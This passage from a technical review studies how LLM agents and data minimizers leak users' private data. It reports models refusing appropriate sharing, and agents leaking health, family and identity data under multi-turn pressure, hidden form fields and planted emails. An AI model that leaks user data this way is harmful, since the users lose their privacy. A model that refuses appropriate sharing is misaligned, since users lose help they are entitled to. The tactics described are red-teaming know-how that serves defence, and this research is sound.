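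A user can shift this balance through the privacy directive. When the directive also allowed sharing personal facts to make the conversation more pleasant, AirGapAgent answered more legitimate questions but leaked more under attack. A directive to share only the minimum had the opposite effect. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more capable models can complete tasks with less private data, which suggests that the loss of usefulness could shrink. But it also found that the leading models of the time had trouble predicting how little data a task needs, as a minimizer must.

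### How privacy falls when nobody attacks the minimizer

The attacker's message caused GPT-4's ten-point drop without reaching the minimizer. This was possible because AirGapAgent has two chances to protect an item. The minimizer can withhold it, and if the minimizer releases it by mistake, the agent can still refuse to share it. The agent often does refuse when the counterparty asks a plain question, which hides the minimizer's mistake, but it stops refusing when the counterparty tells a convincing story.

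Let $r$ be the share of private items that the minimizer releases by mistake, and $s$ the share of those that the attacker then gets out of the agent. The share of private items that leak, $L$, is

$$L = r \times s \leq r$$

The attack can raise $s$ to at most 1 but cannot change $r$. The researchers' multiple-choice scoring follows this formula because it counts a leak only if the minimizer released the field and the agent chose the true value. GPT-4 leaked 13.2% of private items under attack, so its minimizer must have released at least 13.2% of them. Only 3.0% leaked under the plain questions, so those results did not reveal this.

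For Gemini Ultra on the full dataset, the researchers also measured $r$ directly. The minimizer left out about 90% of private items, so $r$ is about 0.10, and about ten of every 100 private items reach the agent. Plain questions obtained about three of those ten, and the attack obtained about seven. Even an attacker who deceived the agent every time could get only those ten. Without a minimizer, the same attack obtained 67 of the 100.

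The agent also seems to have been no harder to deceive than before. It gave up about two thirds of the private items it held, both when it held all of them and when it held only ten. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the items a minimizer releases by mistake are likely to be borderline cases. But one would expect similar rates from a design that reduces what the agent holds and leaves the agent itself unchanged.

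### Which fields the minimizer gets wrong

The average is 90%, but fields differ widely. The table shows the percentages for some of them when Gemini Ultra was under attack, counting only the tasks in which the field was private.

| Field | Left out of the minimized set | Privacy, multiple choice | Privacy, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Social security number | 100 | 100 | 99 |
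| Home address | 83 | 83 | 82 |
| Physical health | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| Gender | 73 | 73 | 39 |
| Name | 63 | 65 | 43 |
| Age | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Exercise hours | 40 | 92 | 100 |
| Pet ownership | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| All 26 fields | 90 | 93 | 84 |

In these tasks, an attacker could have obtained the user's age half the time but never the medication list. Many of the mistakes involved ordinary facts that people mention without much thought, such as a name or gender. But the minimizer also released physical health conditions in 18% of the cases where they were private, and disabilities in 24%. The average gives equal weight to leaking a disability and leaking a weekly exercise habit, though most users would probably not consider them equally harmful.

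In the row for exercise hours, the minimizer released the field in 60% of the cases where it was private, but the agent disclosed it in only 8% of cases in the multiple-choice test. The agent's own judgement can therefore still make up for some of the minimizer's errors, but only if the attacker's story fails to convince the agent.

### Why the open-ended scores look worse

When the agent had to answer in its own words, its privacy score under attack was about 84%, compared with 93% for multiple choice. This seems to break the bound, because if only 10% of private items reached the agent, it should not be able to leak 16% of them.

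The scoring method explains most of this. In the open-ended test, any reply other than a refusal counted as a leak, whether or not it contained the user's data. In the clearest case, pet ownership, the minimizer never released the information when it was private, yet the agent scored only 30%, so it usually said something about pets without having any information about them. A made-up answer doesn't reveal the user's data, so the attack failed by the researchers' own definition.

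Other answers were probably informed guesses. The low scores for gender and name fit this explanation, because an agent that has an email address can often work out both. Such a guess can harm the user as much as a leak would, and it falls under the exception for what the released data implies. The scores don't separate informed guesses from inventions, so the true rate of harmful answers is unknown. One measure, BLEU, compares the wording of two texts, so it could also penalize proper refusals. It gave only 0.12 out of 1 to a refusal that also explained that the address was missing. But a simpler check for the words of the refusal produced almost the same average, so wording accounts for little of the gap.

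Bagdasarian and colleagues attribute the lower open-ended scores to the agent no longer having a list of options to guess from. That explains why utility fell from 90.3% to 80.4%, but not why privacy fell, since fewer lucky guesses should have improved privacy.

The multiple-choice score has the opposite weakness, because it counts every answer about a withheld field as safe, even a correct one. The agent chose the true value for 32% of private items, but only 7% counted as leaks, because it answered the other 25% correctly without having the field. When it answered without the field, it was right more than half the time, compared with a third for random choice among the three possible values. Either the false options were easy to spot or the released fields contained clues. An outsider with a short list of candidates, such as two possible employers, might learn something from such an agent.

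### When the user's task is vague

The minimizer relies only on the task description to select data, so Bagdasarian and colleagues tested it with descriptions that had little detail. They replaced each full description with the name of its general domain, such as healthcare or recommendations, and asked questions that contained no attack. The table shows the percentage of private fields that the minimizer left out.

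| Task | Full description | Domain only |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's appointment | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Booking a table | 91.4 | 81.8 |
| Job interview | 86.0 | 79.5 |
| Flu vaccine appointment | 94.4 | 56.7 |
| Social worker's visit | 76.5 | 53.5 |
| Restaurant recommendation | 89.0 | 37.4 |
| Vacation recommendation | 88.5 | 35.2 |
| Movie recommendation | 94.3 | 34.8 |
| Average | 89.6 | 56.9 |

A minimizer given only the information that the user wants a recommendation has no basis for determining whether favorite films or favorite foods are relevant, so it has reason to release both. The doctor's appointment task lost no privacy, probably because a doctor may properly see most of what the minimizer would release for a vague healthcare task.

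The average privacy score fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The agent received the same vague description, so it was also less able to catch the minimizer's mistakes. It caught none of them for the vaccine appointment but still caught most for the table booking, where the privacy score was 96.6%. The researchers did not combine vague tasks with the attack, but the bound can be calculated for that case. With 56.9% of private fields left out, $r$ rises from about 0.10 to 0.43, so a fully successful deceiver could obtain 43% of the private fields.

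Naming only the domain is an extreme case, since few people would ask an assistant to handle "recommendations". But real requests are often short, and working out what data a task described in ordinary language requires was still an open problem in 2026, according to Kochar and colleagues.

Newer models also have trouble with missing details. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether it was acceptable to share particular pieces of information. Many of the models' errors came from filling gaps with plausible assumptions. For example, Gemini approved sending clients' insurance information to a coworker over Slack because it assumed the company had standard security rules.

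In these tests, the models more often shared too little than too much. With a neutral prompt on one of the two datasets, 86% to 92% of their decisions to share were correct, but they approved only 63% to 76% of the cases where sharing was appropriate. A vague task can therefore lead a model to share too much or too little, depending on what is missing. More data looks relevant when the task covers many possible errands, while a specific request with unexplained details looks suspicious.

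Adding the missing details improved the first of these figures by up to 13.3% and the second by up to 22.3%. These gains are probably an upper limit, because the researchers generated the details to fit the known right answer, while a real clarification could support either answer. On the same dataset, the most useful detail for all three models was whether the person concerned had consented.

This is awkward for an air-gapped minimizer. Consent is also one of the claims attackers invent most often, so the minimizer cannot safely accept it from the counterparty. The user has to give consent, either in the original task or in answer to a later question.

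### Limits of the evidence

Gemini Ultra produced the labels, so a high score for a Gemini Ultra minimizer partly measures the model's agreement with itself. Bagdasarian and colleagues call its lead in utility unsurprising for that reason. Some labels are also debatable. For example, vacation preferences are labeled appropriate to share in a job interview, on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when scheduling shifts.

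Real users' privacy preferences differ more from a model's general sense of privacy than these scores suggest. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, compared models' judgements with survey answers about sharing data from smart-home assistants. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which is high only if a model approves most of what the user would approve and little else. For the cases that users found acceptable, models relying on general norms scored 27.1% (GPT-5), 40.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 49.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). When given 60 earlier decisions by the same user, they scored between 79.0% and 81.8%. The gain was smaller on a second survey, about student data.

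These surveys asked about hypothetical situations, and people may decide differently when they are booking a real table. No single set of norms could match users who disagree. Still, the finding matters for the bound, because its 10% is a share of what Gemini Ultra considered private, and a user who regards their phone number as private would count more of the released data as a loss. A minimizer could learn from the user's earlier decisions and keep the air gap, as long as the record of those decisions contains nothing that a counterparty wrote.

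The user data was also much tidier than real data, because each synthetic profile was a list of labelled fields with short values. A real mailbox has no label that separates a restaurant's confirmation from a message about a diagnosis, and one email may contain both. The minimizer would have to read the contents before deciding, which is harder than judging a list of labels and exposes it to text written by strangers. Bagdasarian and colleagues leave the problem of representing a full user profile to others, and say it remains to be studied whether a language model can give meaningful guarantees about what it removes.

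Finally, the attacker could ask only one question per item. The researchers chose this as the hardest setting for an attacker, so the measured leak of about 7% probably understates what an attacker could get by asking more. More questions would not raise the limit of 10% as long as the minimizer does not run again with the conversation in view, but they would give the attacker more chances to reach it and to piece together what the released fields imply.

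## Plausible requests and pressure over several turns

In the AirGapAgent experiments, the attacker had one question for each item it wanted. A real counterparty can hold a whole conversation, so it can be helpful before asking for anything private, change its approach after a refusal, and return to a subject later. If the agent holds private data, each turn gives the counterparty another chance to extract it. How much a minimizer helps depends on whether it runs once, before the conversation, or again on every turn.

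### How a patient counterparty works

In *CONVERSE*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) had a language model play a travel agency, an estate agency or an insurer that tries to draw private facts out of a user's assistant. In the conversations they analysed, the travel agency first recommended places to climb and dive that suited the user. It asked for private data only in the second or third turn, when the two sides had often settled on a destination and a price. In one case, the agency priced the whole itinerary at €1,025 and then asked for the names of the user's relatives. It said insurance for the climbing and diving trips required these names.

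The assistant looked up the names in the user's data and passed them on without asking who required them or why a phone number for emergencies would not be enough. In all five privacy attacks that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the request seemed relevant to the task, so the assistant fetched the data and forwarded it. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show which tactic caused the leaks.

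A restaurant could do the same. It would first offer a table and discuss the menu, then ask about allergies, which is a legitimate question. It could then ask about health more generally, citing food safety. If the agent declines, the restaurant could ask for something narrower that sounds more reasonable. It would leave the booking unconfirmed throughout, because the agent has no reason to keep talking once it has a table.

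In *SwarmLeak*, Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026) sorted conversational pressure into seven types and tested them in simulated workplace group chats. The attacker posed as a colleague. The target agent could look up a record with five protected fields, such as name and date of birth, but had an explicit policy against posting them. The table gives the results for a single attacker against GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

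| Type of pressure | How it works | Conversations with a leak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A stalled task creates time pressure | 50.0 |
| Routine handoff | Disclosure looks like a normal step in passing on work | 62.5 |
| Verification | A check seems to need the protected fields | 50.0 |
| Reciprocity | The attacker shares something first and invites the same in return | 58.3 |
| Task dependency | The protected values become inputs to the task | 45.8 |
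| Steered recommendation | The attacker asks what to do next and leads the agent towards disclosure | 83.3 |
| Consistency trap | The attacker collects advice from the agent and later cites it as a reason to disclose | 62.5 |

Each figure comes from 24 conversations, so most of the differences amount to only a few of them. Only the steered recommendation stands out, with leaks in 20 of 24. The attackers had instructions not to invent emergencies or claim authority that their role didn't give them, so the leaks show that pressure and framing can extract data without the outright lies of context hijacking.

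Leak rates depended far more on the model than on the type of pressure. Against a single attacker, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning leaked in 99.4% of conversations, GPT-OSS 120B in 58.9%, GLM 5.2 in 0.6% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B in none. In one conversation, Nemotron withheld the record in two replies and posted all five fields in the third. Four colluding attackers did no better than one with the same computing budget.

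### The CMPL audit

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) measures what an attacker gains by planning. In its framework, CMPL (Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage), an attacking language model converses with an agent for up to 100 turns. The agent's prompt contains a task, a person's profile and a label marking each attribute as appropriate or inappropriate to reveal. In one scenario, the agent represents a hospital and answers an insurer's questions about a claim. In another, it schedules a job interview using the candidate's calendar.

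On each turn, the attacker's strategist reads the conversation so far and updates a plan, and then a prompt generator turns the next part of the plan into a polite message. Das and colleagues tried two kinds of strategist. One writes three to six sub-goals and works through them. The other, which they call reactive, picks only a tactic for the next message. The strategist has instructions to keep the conversation plausible for the task and not to repeat a question word for word.

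In one conversation, the attacker wanted the patient's family medical history. It asked about risk factors in general, and the agent replied that the records contained no family history of coronary disease. The attacker then asked about hereditary markers and mentioned new guidelines, and the agent disclosed that a relative on the patient's mother's side had died early of a heart attack.

An attacker can't be sure that such an answer is true, so a third language model acts as auditor. It has access to the true value and checks the conversation for a leak after each turn. Das and colleagues reviewed its decisions by hand and found no false alarms. For family medical history, it missed one leak per attacker, so the success rates below are slightly too low.

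Each attacker tried to obtain the family history of 20 patients. The reactive attacker succeeded for 75% of them and the sub-goal attacker for 65%. Das and colleagues compared these with two older attacks. The single-message attack from the AirGapAgent work, repeated as many times as the planning attackers had turns, succeeded for 15%, and an earlier multi-turn attack succeeded for 55%. In the interview scenario, neither of the older attacks obtained anything, while the planning attackers succeeded for 35% to 55% of candidates, depending on the target and the strategist.

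With 20 people per setting, the gap between 15% and 75% is 3 people versus 15, which is too large to be luck. The gap between 55% and 65% is only two people, so it shows little. The solid result is that an attacker who remembers the conversation does much better than one who starts over each time.

Das and colleagues also varied the attacker's model while keeping the agent on Qwen 2.5 32B. The attacker's success rate rose from 55% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 65% with 32 billion parameters and 90% with 70 billion. The middle model comes from a different family than the other two, so the models differed in more than size. Zhang and Yang found a much weaker effect in their simulations. Upgrading the attacker from GPT-4.1 mini to the larger GPT-4.1 raised the leak score only from 31.2% to 33.0%, while the same upgrade for the defender cut it to 16.5%. The attackers in that test were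 following basic instructions, and a larger model may help an attacker mainly when it has a long plan to carry out.

The attackers also kept the task open. With an honest counterparty, the agent usually finished within two to five turns. Under attack, it finished much later or not at all, and in each of the main settings, at most two leaks came after it had finished. Leaving once the task is done therefore gives the agent little protection, since the counterparty decides when to confirm the booking or approve the claim.

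### When leaks happen

Das and colleagues report that the likelihood of a leak per turn peaks after 10 to 20 turns and then falls. They estimate it from $P_t$, the share of conversations that have leaked by turn $t$:

$$\gamma_t = 1 - (1 - P_t)^{1/t}$$

$\gamma_t$ is the constant chance of a leak per turn that would have produced $P_t$. For example, if 35% of conversations had leaked by turn 15, $\gamma_{15}$ would be about 2.8%. Because $\gamma_t$ averages over all turns so far, the turn where it peaks is not necessarily the one where a leak is most likely.

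The peak at 10 to 20 turns describes the sub-goal attacker looking for confidential meetings in a candidate's calendar. But the reactive attacker's figure in the same setting started high and then declined, so a developer who watched only turns 10 to 20 would miss many of its successes.

Das and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from attackers running out of ideas and agents growing more wary. Part of it may simply be that each conversation ends once the agent leaks information, so the later turns contain mostly agents that have already resisted for a long time.

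### Inference without disclosure

An agent can give a secret away without stating it. In one of the insurance conversations, the agent mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly concluded that the patient had depression.

To count such cases, Das and colleagues gave the attacker a predictor that guessed the patient's mental health condition 20 times from slightly altered versions of the conversation. They counted a leak when at least 90% of the guesses agreed on the correct condition. By this measure, the sub-goal attacker succeeded for 70% of patients and the reactive attacker for 60%.

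The attacker was also confidently wrong at times. It assigned a condition to every patient who had none, often because the agent had talked about depression or anxiety in general terms. Only the auditor knew which guesses were right, so the 70% overstates what a real attacker would have learned. A false diagnosis could still harm a patient if an insurer acted on it.

Clues add up according to Bayes' rule. If the clues are independent of each other given the patient's condition, each one multiplies the odds:

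$$\text{odds after } n \text{ answers} = \text{odds before} \times \ell_1 \times \ell_2 \times \cdots \times \ell_n$$

Here $\ell_i$ is how many times as likely the $i$-th answer is from someone with the condition as from someone without it. Suppose one person in ten has the condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. An answer that is three times as likely from someone with the condition raises the probability from 10% to 25%. Three such answers together raise it to 75%. An agent that checks each answer separately would not find any of them alarming.

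An attacker can split a sensitive question into harmless parts. Das and Fioretto (2026) call this a mosaic attack in *NEUROFILTER*. They look for signs of it in a model's internal activations, because filters that read one message at a time miss an intention spread over many. In the restaurant booking, questions about alcohol, foods to avoid and fixed meal times are all ordinary, but the answers together may point to a particular medicine.

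An attacker can apply the same idea systematically with yes-or-no questions. If each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, finding one value among $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ questions, or about ten for a thousand medicines. Refusals can be as informative as answers. If an agent says "no" to every medicine the user doesn't take but declines to comment on the one they do, the attacker can tell which one it is.

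An agent that never received the medication list cannot leak it through its refusals. But withholding a diagnosis does little to protect it if the minimized set includes the prescription, which can reveal the diagnosis.

### ConVerse and requests that fit the task

Gomaa and colleagues built a larger test, ConVerse, around requests that are hard to tell apart from normal business. It has 12 invented users, four each in travel planning, real estate and insurance, whose emails, calendars, medical histories and bank records the assistant can query. Each of the 611 privacy attacks targets one piece of information and includes a reason that sounds relevant to the task. GPT-5 judges whether text the researchers marked as private appears in the assistant's messages to the outside agent.

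The table shows the results for travel planning, along with how much of the travel plan each assistant completed.

| Assistant's model | Attack success rate (%) | Plan completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini | 53.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2 | 90.5 |
| Grok 3 | 68.0 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5 | 88.5 | 96.6 |

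Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, since the four assistants that completed over 90% of the plan also leaked the most. But Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more of the plan than o3-mini and leaked about half as often, so the relation is loose.

Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave models a task, a document and a written privacy policy, then had another model try to extract the protected facts. The frontier models of early 2026 withheld over 99% of these facts, while the weakest small open models leaked more than half. Across 20 models, those that scored higher on a test of graduate-level science also tended to protect privacy better (a correlation of 0.75).

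The written policy may explain much of the difference. The assistants in ConVerse started with the user's task and a description of the available data and tools, but had to work out for themselves what was private. Capable models are good at following a stated rule, but without one, their skill at finding and supplying whatever seems useful for a task can work against the user.

Privacy scores also depend on the attacker. GPT-OSS 120B had almost perfect privacy scores in the tests by Zheng and colleagues but leaked in more than half of its conversations with a single attacker in SwarmLeak, although it had a written policy both times. The two tests use different tasks and measures, but their attackers also differed. The first used an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, with prompts written in advance and at most six turns. The second used GLM 5.2, which could adapt its approach until it ran out of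 budget. A score above 99% against one attacker may therefore not hold against a more persistent one.

### Closeness to the task

Gomaa and colleagues sorted the targeted data into three kinds by how closely it related to the task. In the real estate scenario, one email from the user's partner contains all three. She mentions the number of bedrooms they want, an appointment at a fertility clinic because they hope to have children after the move, and her father's promotion at a named company. The estate agency needs to know the number of bedrooms. The fertility appointment has some bearing on the size of the home, but the agency doesn't need to know about it. The father's job has nothing to do with the purchase.

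The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 leaked each kind of data.

| Data targeted | Insurance (%) | Real estate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for the task in a less detailed form | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Related to the task but private | 83.2 | 77.8 |
| Unrelated to the task | 57.7 | 71.7 |

The figures for unrelated data are uncertain, by about 18 percentage points either way for insurance, but the order is the same in both scenarios. The same model leaked 96.2% of the targeted health data to an insurer and 50.0% to an estate agency. An insurer's need for a medical detail is easy to justify, and the assistant rarely required more than a reason before sharing data.

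This is bad news for data minimizers, because they also decide based on what the task requires. Data close to the task is the hardest for a minimizer to judge, and an attacker has to invent the least to justify a request for it. But the evidence is indirect, because CMPL and ConVerse measure how easily a counterparty can persuade an agent to disclose data it has access to, and neither tests an air-gapped minimizer. In CMPL, the agent's prompt contained the person's whole profile, and in ConVerse the assistant could query all of the user's data.

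### Why a yes-or-no decision is not enough

The highest leak rates in the table are for data that the assistant was right to share in some form. For example, one user's records say that his partner's parents visit every month from Vancouver. An estate agency needs to know that the home should have space for guests, but not who visits, how often or from where.

A minimizer that releases a whole field or nothing, as AirGapAgent's does, cannot express this difference. For a fact with value $v$, the task calls for a coarser version, $g(v)$:

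$$M(v) \in \{v, \varnothing\} \qquad \text{but the task needs } g(v)$$

Suppose the allergy entry in the restaurant example reads "peanuts, admitted to hospital last March, carries an adrenaline injector". Withholding the entry may put the guest in danger, but if the minimizer releases it, the agent also learns about the hospital admission. The restaurant can then get that information by asking for more detail about the allergy. It doesn't have to lie, because restaurants have a legitimate reason to ask about allergies.

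Agents rarely reduce the detail of the information they share on their own. In one of the travel conversations, the agency asked about recent purchases of outdoor gear, supposedly for a safety assessment. Saying that the user owned climbing and diving equipment would have been enough, but the assistant listed both purchases with the date, price and shop.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness with no attacker present. They gave models a long list of facts about a user and asked for a message to a particular recipient. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. They call this a granularity failure because the model finds the right subject but fails to separate the necessary details from the rest.

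A designer could split each entry into smaller fields, so that the minimizer decides separately whether to share "peanuts" and the hospital admission. This works for a structured profile, but the partner's email has no fields to split. The minimizer could instead write a less detailed version itself, which is called abstraction. Researchers have since tested defences of this kind on ConVerse.

### One minimized set or a new one each turn

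If the minimizer runs once, before the counterparty speaks, the share of private items leaked is $L = r \times s \leq r$, however long the conversation lasts. Here $r$ is the share of private items that the minimizer releases by mistake, and $s$ is the share of those that the attacker obtains. More turns can raise $s$ but not $r$. For Gemini Ultra's minimizer, $r$ is roughly 10%. If planning raised an attacker's success from 15% to 75%, as it did in CMPL, the leak would grow from 1.5% to 7.5% of private items. Even with unlimited turns, the attacker could not obtain more than 10%.

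A designer may still want the minimizer to run again during the conversation. The restaurant might ask for a card number to hold the table, which nobody could have predicted from the task. If the system selects data afresh on every turn, the agent ends up with everything that any of the runs released:

$$U_{min}^{(1)} \cup U_{min}^{(2)} \cup \cdots \cup U_{min}^{(n)}$$

A single mistake is then enough, and later runs cannot undo it, because the agent may already have passed the item on. If each run wrongly releases the medication list with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in $n$ runs is

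$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The table uses an invented error rate of 2% per run.

| Runs | Chance of at least one mistake (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 33.2 |
| 50 | 63.6 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a rate for a minimizer that runs on every turn. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a minimizer that misjudges a case once will often misjudge it again for the same reason. With an average error rate of 2% per run, the risk of at least one mistake in 20 runs ranges from 2%, if the minimizer makes the same decision every time, to 40%, if no two mistakes ever occur in the same conversation.

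The results of Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that real models are somewhere between leaking the same facts every time and leaking every fact with the same independent risk each time. Over 40 writing tasks, GPT-5 revealed 9.6% of a user's facts at least once in a message where they didn't belong. When the researchers ran every task five times, the figure rose to 25.1%. It would have stayed at 9.6% in the first case and reached about 40% in the second.

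The experiment involved no attacker, and the model was writing messages rather than selecting data. Still, it closely resembles a minimizer's repeated decisions about the same person. Training can limit the accumulation. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model revealed about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks of this kind, while a version with additional training stayed below 5%.

### When the attacker adapts

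An attacker who learns from each attempt can make the error rate rise during the conversation. The formula then needs a separate rate, $p_t$, for each run:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \cdots (1 - p_n)$$

If the error rate started at 2% and rose by one percentage point per run, the probability of at least one mistake in 20 runs would be 92%, compared with 33% at a constant 2%. These numbers are also invented. The rising rate applies only if the attacker's actions can reach the minimizer. A minimizer that reruns on only the original task and the user's data can make new random mistakes, but the attacker cannot steer them.

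*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured adaptation directly, though on agents rather than minimizers. The attacker had up to 15 rounds to make a model break a rule, for example by revealing a password or approving a paper. The defending model started each round with no memory of earlier rounds. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of cases, respectively.

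This growth alone doesn't prove that the attacker learned anything. With a constant 1% chance of success per round, an attacker would succeed in 14% of cases within 15 rounds just by repetition. A separate comparison on three of the scenarios gives stronger evidence of learning. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, while one without that history succeeded in none with the same number of attempts.

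Memory helped the defender as well. In a similar test, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. A minimizer that starts afresh on every turn lacks this advantage. Letting it read the conversation could provide the same advantage, but would also expose it to the attacker's text.

An error rate measured against known attacks can also become outdated quickly. In the simulations by Zhang and Yang, forged consent messages got past a defence that had worked against the earlier attacks.

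Low leak rates are difficult to establish. Muse Glimmer 30B leaked nothing in 336 SwarmLeak conversations, but Farajidizaji and colleagues point out that this does not rule out a true rate of about 1%. GLM 5.2 leaked once in 168 conversations with a single attacker. At that rate, an attacker who could keep starting new conversations would have an even chance of success after about 116.

The same arithmetic applies to a minimizer that runs on every turn. Its error rate per run would have to be about 0.05% to keep the risk of an error over 20 independent runs below 1%. To be 95% confident of that rate, a developer would need about 6,000 tests in a row without a mistake, and the result would hold only for attacks like those in the tests. A system takes the risk only once if it stores its first minimized set and reuses it, even when the counterparty starts a new conversation about the same booking.

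## How outside text can reach the minimizer

A minimizer that is itself a language model can be misled in the same way as the agent it protects. Bagdasarian and colleagues built AirGapAgent's minimizer and agent from the same off-the-shelf models, changing only the prompts. If the restaurant's story about drug interactions appeared in the minimizer's prompt, it could mislead the minimizer for the same reasons it could mislead the agent. The air gap protects the minimizer only by keeping the counterparty's messages away from it, so it doesn't help once false text reaches the minimizer.

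This can be stated as something to test. Let $U_{own}$ be the data that the user or the user's own devices created, and let $w$ be everything outsiders have written that the system could read. The separation is complete if the minimizer selects the same items from $U_{own}$ whatever the outsiders wrote:

$$M(t, U_{own}, w) = M(t, U_{own}, w') \text{ for all } w \text{ and } w'$$

A language model's output varies from run to run, so the minimizer should release each item equally often with either text. If it releases the medication list more often with one text than with the other, outsiders can influence the minimizer.

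The air gap protects a real system only if seven conditions hold. Bagdasarian and colleagues state some of them as assumptions and leave others implicit.

1. The user fixes the task before the system reads any outside content, and the agent does not rewrite it.
2. Emails, invitations and files in the user data store cannot steer the minimizer, although outsiders wrote some of them.
3. The agent that talks to the counterparty cannot send queries to the minimizer.
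4. The system does not run the minimizer again on grounds that the counterparty supplied.
5. Data from earlier tasks does not stay in memory.
6. The agent has no other route to the data.
7. The minimizer's rules do not come from contaminated conversations.

Leftover data in memory and other routes to the data let the agent get around the minimizer's decision, even when the minimizer has not been misled.

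### The task that the minimizer receives

In the AirGapAgent experiments, the researchers wrote each task. A real user might say "sort out dinner on Friday", and the agent would read emails and web pages to work out what that involves. If the agent writes a fuller task description for the minimizer, that description can include text written by outsiders. Suppose the restaurant states on its website that every reservation includes a health check. The agent might turn the request into "book a table and complete the restaurant's health check", and the minimizer would release the medication list. That decision would be correct for the task it was given, but part of the task came from the restaurant.

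Changing the task is enough to change what a minimizer selects. Yu and colleagues replaced the task given to MINIM, their minimizer for agents that operate a screen, with general browsing and kept the screen's contents the same. The necessity scores of items such as the checkout button fell substantially. A minimizer should adjust its scores to the task, but this means that anyone who can edit the task can change what it selects without altering the data.

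A developer can check for this by running the same request against two versions of the restaurant's website and logging the exact task text that reaches the minimizer, which should be identical both times. The simplest way to achieve this is to pass on the user's own words, but short requests can be vague, and AirGapAgent's minimizer released far more private data when the task was vague. The system could also ask the user for the missing details before it reads any outside text.

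### Forms that complete a vague task

When a user tells an agent to "fill in this form", an outsider who wrote the form can define the task without rewriting anything. Any data the form requires then seems necessary.

Dos Santos, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Fill This Form*, tested how much data an attacker can obtain this way. They made 100 web pages that each showed one email field and a submit button. The pages also contained fields hidden from people, for example by being nearly transparent or having no size. A browser agent still finds these fields because it reads the page's code. The researchers call the attack Ghost Field Exfiltration. It needs no injected instruction, since the agent is only doing what the user asked.

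A tester gave Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, synthetic data about a person and told it to fill in each page. The extension ran in a mode that doesn't ask for confirmation. The hidden fields captured all the targeted data in 64% of tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, 27% with Sonnet 4.6 and 19% with Opus 4.6. The table shows the percentages by type of data, each based on 20 tests.

| Model | Personal identification | Professional data | Location | Infrastructure secrets | Cryptocurrency (Web3) assets |
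|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 95 | 95 | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rates understate the risk for ordinary personal data, because two fifths of the tests targeted secrets such as access keys, which the stronger models never entered. For the other three types, the average rates are 90%, 45% and 32%. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the models recognized sensitive kinds of data but not the abuse of the form. Recognizing the kind of data helps protect a private key, which hardly any form should ask for, but not a phone number, which many forms have good reason to request.

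The way the user supplied the data also mattered. When the tester pasted it into the chat, Sonnet filled in everything in 45% of tests and Opus in 39%. When the agent had to read the data from an open PDF or a link, both rates were below 12%. The researchers suggest that the agent treats data the user has handed over as already approved. If so, a minimized set could have the same effect, because the agent also receives it as data it may use. AirGapAgent's results show no sign of this, since its agent gave up about two thirds of the private items it held with or without a minimizer. However, those models were much older.

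The extension had no minimizer, and adding one would not necessarily solve the problem. A minimizer given only the words "fill in this form" cannot tell which data the form needs, so a designer may want to give it the form too. If it reads the page's code, a hidden field looks as necessary as a visible one. If it receives only what the user sees, hidden fields are excluded, but the attacker can display the extra fields, as the website in the GapLeak experiments did. Designers can test for this weakness by adding hidden and visible fields to a form and checking whether the minimized set grows.

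### Text planted in the user's records

AirGapAgent's minimizer has to read the user data store, and outsiders can write to much of it. Anyone who knows the user's email address can add a message to the mailbox. In that case the store contains both kinds of data, $U = U_{own} \cup w$, and the base context becomes

$$c_0 = (t, U_{own} \cup w)$$

The attacker's text is now part of the base context, although the attacker never exchanged a message with the minimizer. Bagdasarian and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the whole store is trusted. That assumption held in their experiments because they generated every profile themselves.

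The attacker has to plant the text before the user states the task, but this isn't difficult. A restaurant can send a newsletter to everyone who has eaten there, with a line saying that its kitchen checks all guests' medications before each visit. The newsletter is then already in the mailbox when someone books a table. An attacker might also disguise planted text as the user's own note about what to share, much like the forged user approvals that deceived email assistants. Unlike a message in a conversation, a planted email can also work repeatedly, because the minimizer may read it again for every new task.

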